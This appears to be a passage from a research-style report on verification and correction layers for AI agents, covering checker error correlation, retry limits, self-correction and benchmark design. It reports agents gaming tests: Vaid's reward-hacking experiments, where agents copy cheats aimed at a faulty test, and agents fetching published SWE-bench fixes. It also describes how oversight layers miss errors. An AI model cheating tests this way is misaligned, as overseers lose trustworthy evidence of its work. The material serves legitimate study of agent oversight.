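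An operator can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The fraction of such cases gives a minimum for the rate at which both accept something false. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, and these become more common as models become more consistent.

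### Whether a different model family helps

Lu and colleagues' results support choosing a verifier from a different model family, but Gorbett and colleagues found only a small benefit. They had 15 open models from five families judge fixed claims, and read each model's verdict with a simple classifier trained on its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in a cross-family pair still accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With the other type, cross-family pairs did slightly worse.

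The formula shows why the effect is small. For two checkers that each miss 10% of errors, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each miss rate to 7% would reduce them to 2.8%. A company that accepts a less accurate verifier for variety could easily end up with more joint misses. The two studies also measured different things, since a model judging a fixed claim doesn't see another model's persuasive reasoning, or reasoning that resembles its own.

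*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used a test closer to ordinary code review. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code and documentation containing 150 planted errors. One review by Opus in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a more capable reviewer rather than from using different models. A small model from a third developer did no better than Opus. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw output, so those results are harder to check.

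When two checks must approve an agent's action, giving the second check different evidence may help more than giving it a different model. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, simulated agents that restart jobs, change permissions and delete files, sometimes based on outdated data. Two checks had to approve each action. The second used either the same model as the first or a different one, and either the same data feed or a separate copy.

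| Second check | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same data | 74.2% |
| Different model, same data | 62.9% |
| Same model, separate data | 33.3% |
| Different model, separate data | 22.9% |

A single check approved 75.0% of the unsafe actions, and repeating it with the same model and data barely helped. A new model reading the same outdated record usually reached the same wrong conclusion. The exact figures come from tests of two very small models with faults the researchers designed, and the benefit of separate data did not appear on a set of financial questions.

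Instructions can also be a shared source of error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that models may agree because they all read an ambiguous instruction the same way. If an airline's policy says "within 24 hours" without specifying whether the clock starts at booking or at payment, a panel of nine models could unanimously approve the wrong refunds. It would help to ask the person who wrote the policy rather than add a tenth model.

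## Correction: when a caught error becomes a finished task

A verifier's verdict has no effect until someone acts on it. If a panel of models rejects the airline's refund after the fact, the money has still left the account and the customer may still need an answer. Correction deals with both problems. An oversight layer starts to raise task scores at this stage because the agent gets another chance to produce a good result.

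### Four routes

| Route | What happens after a fault | In the airline case | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Software restores the earlier state | Software reinstates the booking and reverses the refund | Actions that software can reverse |
| Retry | The agent starts again without learning what was wrong | The agent handles the request from the beginning | A way to stop failed attempts from taking effect |
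| Revision with feedback | The agent learns what was wrong and changes its work | The agent reads the fare rule and explains it to the customer | An accurate description of the fault |
| Selection | The agent makes several attempts and a selector picks one | A selector compares five draft replies | A selector that can recognize a right answer |

Rollback only restores the airline's database to its earlier state, so it raises a task score only if another attempt follows. The other routes often depend on rollback, because an agent can't safely retry a cancellation while the effects of its last attempt are still in the database. Running each attempt on a separate copy of the database avoids this problem, but the customer would still have to take part in every conversation.

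### Detecting, locating and repairing a fault

A layer may detect a fault that the agent then fails to repair, and a correction can also damage work that was right. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, combines these possibilities in one formula. Let p be the agent's chance of getting a step right, c the share of errors that the layer catches (one minus the miss rate), and r the share of caught errors that the agent repairs. Let f be the false alarm rate, and b the share of false alarms after which the agent spoils a right answer. The chance that the step ends up right is

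p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

The earlier example of 1,000 tasks had p = 0.7, c = 0.8, r = 0.5, f = 0.1 and b = 0.2. These values give 0.686 + 0.12 = 0.806, which matches the 806 right results in that table. Correction fixed 120 errors and broke 14 right answers. A study that reports only the net gain of 106 leaves out the 14 customers who would have been better off without the layer.

Correction raises the score only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb. A better agent leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to break, so a layer that helps one agent can lower the score of a better one. With the rates above, the layer breaks even when the agent is right about 95% of the time. An agent that is right 98% of the time would drop to 96.8%.

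The formula doesn't cover finding the fault, which can be the hard part of a long task. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) borrows the V-model, a software engineering method that pairs each stage of design with a test of the same scope. It divides an agent's task into requirements, a plan and individual steps, each with its own verifier. If the step verifier rejects something, the agent redoes that step. If the plan verifier does, the agent plans again and discards only the work that depended on the faulty part.

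In one run, the agent had to name the son of an Italian navigator who sailed for England and explored the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly placed Esparza's birth in Mexico, but its next step returned the wrong person. The step after that asked who had explored the "region" in the previous answer, although that answer was a person, and the agent answered James Cook. Each answer passed its own check because it was the type its step asked for and appeared in a retrieved text. Repeating the last step would not have helped because the fault was in the plan. A simple check that each step produces the type of answer the next step needs would have caught it.

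Afoud and Wu distinguish a near-term claim from a long-term one. The near-term claim is that a few fixed checks add almost no overhead, make an ordinary agent stop for a stated reason, and make it somewhat more accurate. The long-term claim is that verification should be a standard part of every agent's architecture, as testing is in software. They state that their paper does not establish the long-term claim.

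The pilot had 47 runs on five questions, using a small model with 8 billion parameters. Agents without checks never gave an answer. They hit a 12-step limit or, when the researchers removed it, kept going until the model provider refused further requests. An agent with fixed checks and no planner answered eight of ten correctly and declined the other two. Its second pass over the questions repeated the first, so this amounts to four questions out of five. Adding a planner reduced the score to one in ten.

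This gives the near-term claim some support, but the checked agents also had loop guards, such as one that refuses to repeat an identical action. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this guard alone could explain why those agents stopped looping. The pilot also left out the plan verifier, the one that would have caught the James Cook error, so it barely tests the long-term claim.

### The ceiling on retries

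An agent can use more compute to keep retrying until the verifier accepts an output. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that the verifier's mistakes limit the accuracy an agent can reach this way.

Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, the verifier accepts every right attempt, and it accepts wrong ones with probability m, its miss rate. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability p, wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)m, and otherwise wrong and rejected. A rejection leads to a new attempt with the same odds. However many attempts it takes, the accepted answer is therefore right with probability

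p / [p + (1 − p)m].

If an agent is right 30% of the time and its verifier misses 10% of errors, retrying until the verifier accepts an answer produces a correct one at most 81% of the time (0.30 / 0.37), however many retries are allowed.

| Attempts allowed | Right result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 7.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 80.3% | 18.7% | 1.0% |
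| No limit | 81.1% | 18.9% | 0% |

The agent completes far more tasks, but the operator also delivers almost three times as many wrong results as after a single attempt. If a wrong result does more than about 4.3 times as much harm as a right one does good, the operator would be better off delivering nothing. A model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt would beat this arrangement outright. The ceiling disappears only if m is zero, as when a proof checker verifies a proof of a correctly stated theorem.

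The calculation is optimistic because it gives every task the same p. Suppose the agent is right 55% of the time on half the tasks and 5% of the time on the others, which still averages 30%. The ceilings are then 92% and 34%, and across all tasks only 63% of the accepted answers are right. The agent finishes the easy tasks early and spends its later attempts on hard ones, where each attempt is more likely to produce a wrong answer that gets accepted than a right one.

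Stroebl and colleagues observed this when they had models write short programs, with the ordinary tests of the HumanEval benchmark as the verifier. They then used a much longer set of tests to determine which accepted programs were correct. The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Weaker models had more wrong programs among those accepted, and even with unlimited retries, some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. These models are old, but there is a limit to how much retries can improve accuracy for any model whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

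Majority voting selects an answer without a verifier, but if the agent's most common answer to a task is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to be selected.

### Models that revise their own answers

Early work on self-correction seemed to offer a way around the need for a good verifier. A model would answer, criticize its answer and then improve it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the best-known gains had relied on an answer key. The software compared each answer with the key and stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right, so the model never had a chance to spoil it. They repeated the experiments with and without the key:

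| Model and questions | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Other gains came from unfair comparisons. When three copies of a model debated over two rounds, producing nine responses in all, they got 83.0% of the mathematics problems right, while a majority vote over nine responses got 88.2%. In a writing task, the revision instructions had contained requirements missing from the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues added them to the original prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

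Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, repeated the exercise with 29 open models and no outside feedback. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Two of the results, one a gain and one a loss, show why the net effect is hard to predict:

| Model and questions | Right at first | Errors fixed | Right answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
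| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 230 of 1,319 | 381 (35%) | 44 (19%) | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions | 2,921 of 3,270 | 122 (35%) | 159 (5%) | −1.1 points |

Both models fixed 35% of their errors. The small one changed a much larger share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose because it had so few right answers to lose. A poor first attempt may also explain part of its gain. It got only 17% of the problems right on that attempt, whereas Llama-2, an older but larger model, got 62% on a sample from the same benchmark in tests by Huang and colleagues. A better first prompt might have achieved much of what the revision did.

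An operator could try to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained classifiers to make this choice from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For one model, always revising lowered accuracy on the reading questions from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For another model, always revising raised accuracy on causal reasoning from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively lost the whole gain because the classifier never chose a useful revision. These results are exploratory, since the surviving records don't establish that the test data stayed separate from the training data.

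People do better than models at reconsidering their answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and five models to answer questions and then reconsider, with no new information. On multiple-choice mathematics, people improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average, while no model's score changed by more than 1.4 points. For four of the models, revising was statistically no better than answering afresh, and for the fifth, it was slightly worse. When the task was to guess a film reviewer's rating, all five models' revised guesses were further from the true rating. Most of these models are old, though Tao and colleagues report the same pattern with GPT-5.2.

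### Exact feedback and failed repairs

Feedback from outside the model, such as results from a test suite or a gate that returns reasons with its decisions, can provide the missing information, but the model still has to use it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 19 models do this when there is no doubt about the feedback. The writing tasks had rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count, required words in certain positions or a limit on sentence length. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them.

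Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Among the open models, size predicted success poorly, since Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters succeeded 75.8% of the time and Qwen3 with 32 billion only 56.0%. When several models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded in 76% to 85% of cases and the others in 8% to 34%, so the differences didn't come from the first drafts.

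In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. When this happened, Jiang and colleagues tested deleting the earlier conversation while keeping the current draft and its feedback. In length tasks, this raised two models' chances of writing something new at the next step by 42 and 49 percentage points, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 points.

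In the formula, the layer in this experiment had a perfect catch rate and no false alarms, so only the repair rate r varied. The strongest models of 2026 reliably follow exact instructions about a short text. But few faults in an agent's work come with such complete instructions, and even when one does, a smaller model, which a company might choose to save money, may not follow them.

### Where one production agent's gains came from

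Leni is a commercial agent for business analysis. Dastidar, who founded the company behind it, measured how much each part of the system contributes. In spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook, then a separate program, LibreOffice, recalculates every formula. Other code reads back the values, and a small model trained for this purpose compares them with the user's instructions. If the small model flags a discrepancy, Opus can try to fix the workbook, for at most two rounds.

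| System, on 400 spreadsheet tasks | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with a minimal prompt | 80.25% |
| With Leni's prompts and harness | 89.75% |
| With the verification loop as well | 91.25% |

The harness and prompts therefore account for 9.5 of the 11 points gained, and the loop for 1.5. The loop ran on 397 tasks, in which Opus had made 40 errors. The verifier flagged eight of these errors, of which Opus repaired six, and raised no false alarms on the 357 correct workbooks. Catching 20% of errors is weak oversight, but the loop did no visible harm. Dastidar estimates that catching more errors could add up to 8 points, while repairing the flagged ones more reliably could add at most half a point.

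The small specialist model seems to help the loop rescue tasks. When Opus compared the values itself, the loop rescued two tasks instead of six, which fits the evidence that models overlook their own errors. But this was a single run, and nobody tested a large model from another company in the same role. The company estimates internally that splitting the work between a planner and executors added about 10 points on GAIA, a benchmark of long research tasks, while a specialist that chooses a model for each step added 4 and the verification loop added 1.

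These figures come from a vendor testing its own product, and the 80.25% is a leaderboard entry rather than a rerun. The split between harness and loop on the spreadsheet tasks is more credible than the total, because the company traced each of the six rescues. Dastidar also withdrew an earlier GAIA score of 77.6% and replaced it with 75.2%. The earlier score had counted the best of three runs on some tasks, and picking the best run requires an answer key, which customers don't have.

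### JevAct and eleven agents

*Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, a layer that checks an agent's changes to a database and its attempts to give up. Code checks the facts in the records, and a separate model called Kev answers fixed yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. If a check fails, the agent receives the reasons and makes a new proposal. It can revise a database change twice and a decision to give up once, after which JevAct lets the next proposal through without checking it. An agent that keeps proposing a forbidden cancellation can therefore still make it, because JevAct can correct proposals but, unlike a gate, cannot permanently block them.

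The researchers tested eleven agents, though not every agent on every benchmark, and ran each task three times. In the Telecom tasks, the agent guides a customer through repairing a phone connection.

| Benchmark | Agents | At least one success (pass@3) | Success every time (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Telecom | 8 | 8 rose | 8 rose |
| τ²-bench Airline | 6 | 4 rose, 1 unchanged, 1 fell | 4 rose, 2 fell |
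| BFCL | 9 | 4 rose, 5 fell | 9 rose |

On Telecom, pass^3 rose by 16.9 points on average, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. Agents often stopped too early on these tasks, and JevAct listed the steps they had not yet tried. On BFCL, JevAct made agents more consistent but did not widen the range of tasks they could do. Some of those gains are tiny, as small as 0.1 points.

The earlier study of airline gates left open whether an agent benefits from the layer's verdict or just from a second look. *Think Before You Act* tested this by sending every database change back once, whether it was right or wrong. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, pass^3 on the airline tasks was 26% without a layer, 28% with this indiscriminate check and 40% with JevAct, so the verdicts mattered. With gpt-oss-120b, the indiscriminate check raised pass^3 from 32% to 42%, as much as JevAct did, so there is no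 evidence that the layer's judgment helped that agent.

The Telecom gain may not be robust either. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1, which played it in the main tests, pass^3 changed by −1.8 points (95% interval −7.9 to +4.4). As oversight, the layer leaves many errors uncovered. Of 260 database changes that the researchers labeled, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those broke none of the conditions in JevAct's questions, because the questions covered the company's policy and these errors were about what the customer wanted.

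### Rejected work that other agents can still see

After a correction, the rejected attempt usually remains somewhere, perhaps in the conversation or in a folder that other agents use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that leaving it there can undo some of the correction's benefit. The paper's 17 experiments gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so a correct program would fail it. Agents had instructions to report such a problem and not to write code aimed at the test. Those working in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

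When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. In a later experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another experiment, 4 of 68 agents (6%) cheated when the record was empty. When the record included a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%.

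Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission to cheat, and that any cheat in the record also shows agents how. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but the agent can still read code that passes the test, which every honest solution fails. Warnings from honest teammates helped much more when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, and 82% copied one recorded as accepted.

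Not every model showed the effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. The reviewer experiment used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for both reviewer and workers, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Agents doing other work, such as handling refunds for an airline, might respond differently when another agent's action is rejected.

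Vaid did not test the obvious remedy, removing the rejected cheat from the record, but a related result is encouraging. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Afoud and Wu's design would go further by passing on the reason for a rejection without the rejected work, but they have not built that part. For the airline, this would mean keeping the transcript of a wrongful cancellation in the audit log, where reviewers can read it but other agents cannot.

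## What a claim of greater capability has to show

Correction can raise an agent's score, but so can luck, a larger budget or easier tasks. Researchers can credit a change with making an agent better at its work only if they compare the old and new versions under conditions that rule out those explanations.

### The minimum design

| Condition | False conclusion it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same tasks, graded the same way | The new version is better, when it only had easier tasks or a more lenient grader |
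| Same model or same harness | A new harness caused a gain that came from a newer model, or the reverse |
| Equal budget | The design is better, when it only spent more on each task |
| Repeated runs | The change worked, when the new version was only luckier |
| Tasks not used in development | The agent has improved in general, when developers only fixed failures they had already seen |
| More than one model | The change helps agents in general, when it suits one model |

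Using the same tasks isn't enough if some agents can look up the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software, is public, and so are the repairs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that agents with web access running on DeepSeek or Qwen models fetched the published repair in 71% of their attempts. With the DeepSeek models, 96% of the attempts that fetched the repair passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these results and repeated the study offline.

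The score also has to depend on the agent's own work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a data-collection benchmark on which two leading models both scored 97.5 and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness made all the difficult decisions, such as when to retry, and the grader checked the form of the submission instead of its contents. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones, eight models scored from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1.

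Developers who choose test tasks by an agent's earlier results can mistake chance for progress. Suppose they rewrite the agent's prompt and retest it only on the tasks it failed. It would have passed some of them the second time anyway. If the agent fails half of all tasks and 13% of outcomes change from one run to the next, it will pass about 13% of the failed tasks on a rerun with the old prompt.

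Single runs are unreliable on a fixed set of tasks too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their analysis found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

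### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han used reruns as the baseline for judging harnesses. They ran seven models in Claude Code, the similar but open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model one command-line tool and never shortens the conversation history. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Four also attempted most of the others, of which 445 could be scored. Liu and Han reran every model in at least one harness.

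| What differed between two runs | Tasks whose outcome changed (median, 45 hardest tasks) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Swapping the harness therefore changed about as many outcomes as running the same agent again. No harness led consistently; each had the highest pass rate on two models, and two tied on the seventh. Averaged over the models, the largest difference between any two harnesses on the 45 tasks was 1.5 points, well within chance. On the larger set, the data exclude a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons. There, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2).

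The harness did matter for some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, solving 27 in each of two runs while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, OpenCode's lead with that model was under 2 points.

The loss with Qwen probably came from how each harness handles a response that reaches its length limit. Claude Code usually prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. On the larger set, 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. When the researchers raised the limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could still be chance (p = 0.076).

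The choice of harness affected cost more than it affected the success rate. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks the agent solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

### How small a difference a test can detect

Finding no difference between two harnesses is weak evidence that they are equally good if the test was too small to detect a difference. When both harnesses attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one completes and the other fails help to show which is better. If the harnesses are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that completes such a task, so the chance that the same harness completes all n of them is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 6.25% for five tasks and 3.1% for six, so a test with fewer than six such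 tasks can't meet the usual 5% standard.

Two runs on the 45 hardest tasks typically give different results on about six of them. At that rate, a 13-point difference between harnesses would be detected only about half the time, and no difference, however large, would be detected as often as four times in five. With 445 tasks, a difference of about 5 points would be detected that often. The study therefore doesn't rule out smaller effects on individual models, including the 2.4-point gain over Claude Code that Zhipu AI advertises for its own harness.

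A difference that is statistically significant in one run can lose its significance when runs are combined. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

### Evidence for large harness effects

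*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models in the standard harness differed by only 4.9 points. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. The paper acknowledges that different teams built these harnesses with different resources, so public scores can't show which parts made the difference.

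They also ran their own experiment, which tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks, twice each. Moving from a minimal harness to one with retries, self-checks and rollback raised the three models' scores by 8.5, 8.5 and 13.0 points. Within a single harness, the best and worst models differed by 2.5 to 5.0 points. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

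The harness gains are too large for chance to explain, but the ratio is unreliable because its denominator, the variance between models, may be almost all noise. The researchers chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, so this variance was only 2.4 squared points. If 13% of outcomes change between runs, as in Liu and Han's tests, chance alone would produce a variance of about 2.2 among three equally good models. Dividing by such a small number can make the ratio very large.

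*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller harness effects. The researchers repaired or removed 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks, then ran three open models in three harnesses on the remaining 642. Differences between tasks accounted for 31.7% of the variance in outcomes, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. The other 65% was unexplained variation, such as luck on a single attempt. One model, Inkling, was an exception, scoring between 84.1% and 91.6% depending on the harness.

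### What could reconcile the studies

Part of the disagreement comes from what each percentage is a share of. The 0.29% is a share of all variation in single attempts, including luck and the difficulty of the tasks. The medical study by Wang and colleagues instead divided up the variation in average scores, where most of that cancels out. It attributed 58% to the model, 12% to the harness, 12% to their interaction and 18% to reruns. Leaving out tasks and reruns puts the three studies on a similar footing:

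| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 71% | 15% | 15% |
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% |

The two studies that found the model more important now roughly agree. The remaining disagreement is partly due to which models the researchers compared. On one of the medical benchmarks, the variance between harnesses was 0.64 times the variance between models when Wang and colleagues included all five models, but 1.45 times when they included only three.

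The choice of harnesses also matters. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Comparing a badly connected harness with a finished product will therefore show a large effect. But simplicity alone does not seem to cause low scores, because mini-SWE-agent is minimal and kept up with the two full products. Step limits may also affect the results, since Zhang, Xu and colleagues allowed 50 steps per task and Liu and Han allowed 300.

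A harness seems to matter most when it keeps the model from finishing. In the medical tests of calculation and record retrieval, harnesses differed by up to 54 percentage points in how often the agent answered. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, average scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale of 0 to 1. OpenCode's unfinished responses with Qwen fit this pattern.

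Newer models may also need less help from a harness. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that adding search procedures or teams of workers to strong coding agents helped little and often did harm. It suggests that training on agent work has taught models to do what the harness once did for them. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) considers a similar hypothesis. Zhang, Xu and colleagues disagree, citing a case where automated redesign of the harness raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. Running the same harnesses on successive generations of one model would test this more directly.

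### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, since 5 points may be easy to get on one and very difficult on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and an enhancement such as a new tool raises its score to p\*. If a model without the enhancement would need training compute C′ to score p\*, then

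compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

In one early example, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem and a verifier picked the best. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the method improved performance more than the 26-fold increase in training compute did. Training the verifier took only about 0.05% as much compute as training the original model.

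The unit measures how much training an enhancement can replace, but not how much compute the enhancement takes to run. Generating and checking 100 answers took about 200 times as much compute as generating one answer with the small model. Since the compute per answer rises roughly in proportion to a model's size, the small model with its verifier used about seven times as much compute per answer as the large model it beat.

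The estimates are also rough. Davidson, Denain and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and one of their extrapolations gave a gain of 1,200,000, which they thought implausible. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the corrected agent and a better model both completed 806, so the layer's compute-equivalent gain would be the better model's training compute divided by the original model's. Developers often keep those training figures private.

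### The equal-budget test for an oversight layer

If a layer raises an agent's score, its operator should ask whether spending the same money on more attempts or a stronger model would have raised it further. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) reports such a test on 216 programming contest problems, with up to $2 for each. At every budget, asking a model for many independent answers solved more problems than running an agent that could test and debug its code.

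They also derived a rule for comparing methods. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget B pays for B/c attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^(B/c). The best method for a large budget is therefore the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c.

Suppose the agent in the 1,000-task example costs $1 per attempt. It is right 70% of the time, so the negative natural log of its failure rate, divided by cost, is 1.20. With the layer and one round of correction, it is right 80.6% of the time, and the same measure is 1.64 divided by the new cost. The layer therefore beats further attempts only if the total cost stays below about $1.36 per task. The first attempt costs $1 and the 310 second attempts add an average of $0.31 per task, which leaves about five cents for each check.

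This rule favors further attempts because it assumes a free and perfect judge. The programming contest had one, but an airline would have to use a selector, whose mistakes limit how much further attempts can help, or take a vote. If each attempt at a yes-or-no decision is right 70% of the time, a majority of three independent attempts is right 78% of the time, at three times the cost.

The rule also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent. In Liu and Han's tests, only 13% of outcomes changed on a rerun, so the agents almost always passed some tasks and almost always failed others. Even with a perfect judge, a second attempt would raise the success rate by only half that, or 6 to 7 points.

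*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured what several kinds of checking add, averaged over seven models. Some designs told the agent at the start to verify its work, some refused its first attempt to finish, and some had a separate critic model report problems for the agent to fix. Costs are given as multiples of the cost without the check.

| Check | Terminal-Bench: gain in points | Cost | SWE-bench Verified: gain in points | Cost |
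|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03 to 1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Refusing to let the agent finish | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60 to 1.76 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.56 |
| Separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

The critic looks like good value. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised scores by nearly as much as a perfectly judged second attempt might, for at most 4% more money. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and selections of tasks. Results also varied by model and benchmark. The critic design with the largest average gain on Terminal-Bench had the smallest of the four designs on SWE-bench Verified. There, it raised one model's score by 16.1 points and lowered another's by 3.4.

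The smaller the gain, the more runs are needed before comparing costs is useful. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), which checks only selected actions, raised one model's success rate from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost. By extrapolation from Bjarnason and colleagues' figures, reliably detecting a gain of that size would take about 13 runs of each version.

Researchers have to set the budget before the runs start. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) points out that spending and success both arise during a run, so a table of costs cannot show what effect a budget had. In tests by Dan and colleagues, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the typical successful one, probably because agents keep working when they are stuck. This difference does not show that cutting the budget would raise success.

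Imposing an output limit after the runs have finished causes a different problem, because an agent that had to work within the limit from the start might have behaved differently. Liu and Han took finished runs in which the three harnesses had scored within 0.2 points of each other and counted every attempt above a common output limit as a failure. The scores became 53.5%, 49.2% and 33.7%, with the highest score going to the harness in which the agent usually produced the least text and the lowest to the one in which it produced the most.

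Switching to a stronger model can help more than adding a layer. On the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved at most 27, a gap of at least 20 percentage points. None of the 17 checking designs gained that much on average, though Opus also cost several times as much per attempt. To test its own layer, the airline would run four versions several times on new requests: the agent alone, the agent with the layer, the agent with the layer's budget spent on more attempts, and a stronger model at the same total cost.

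## What a claim of better oversight has to show

Even if a layer increased the number of completed requests in the airline's tests, that would not show how many wrongful refunds the layer had caught. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the same flags could lower or raise the number of completed tasks, depending on what the operator did with the flagged results.

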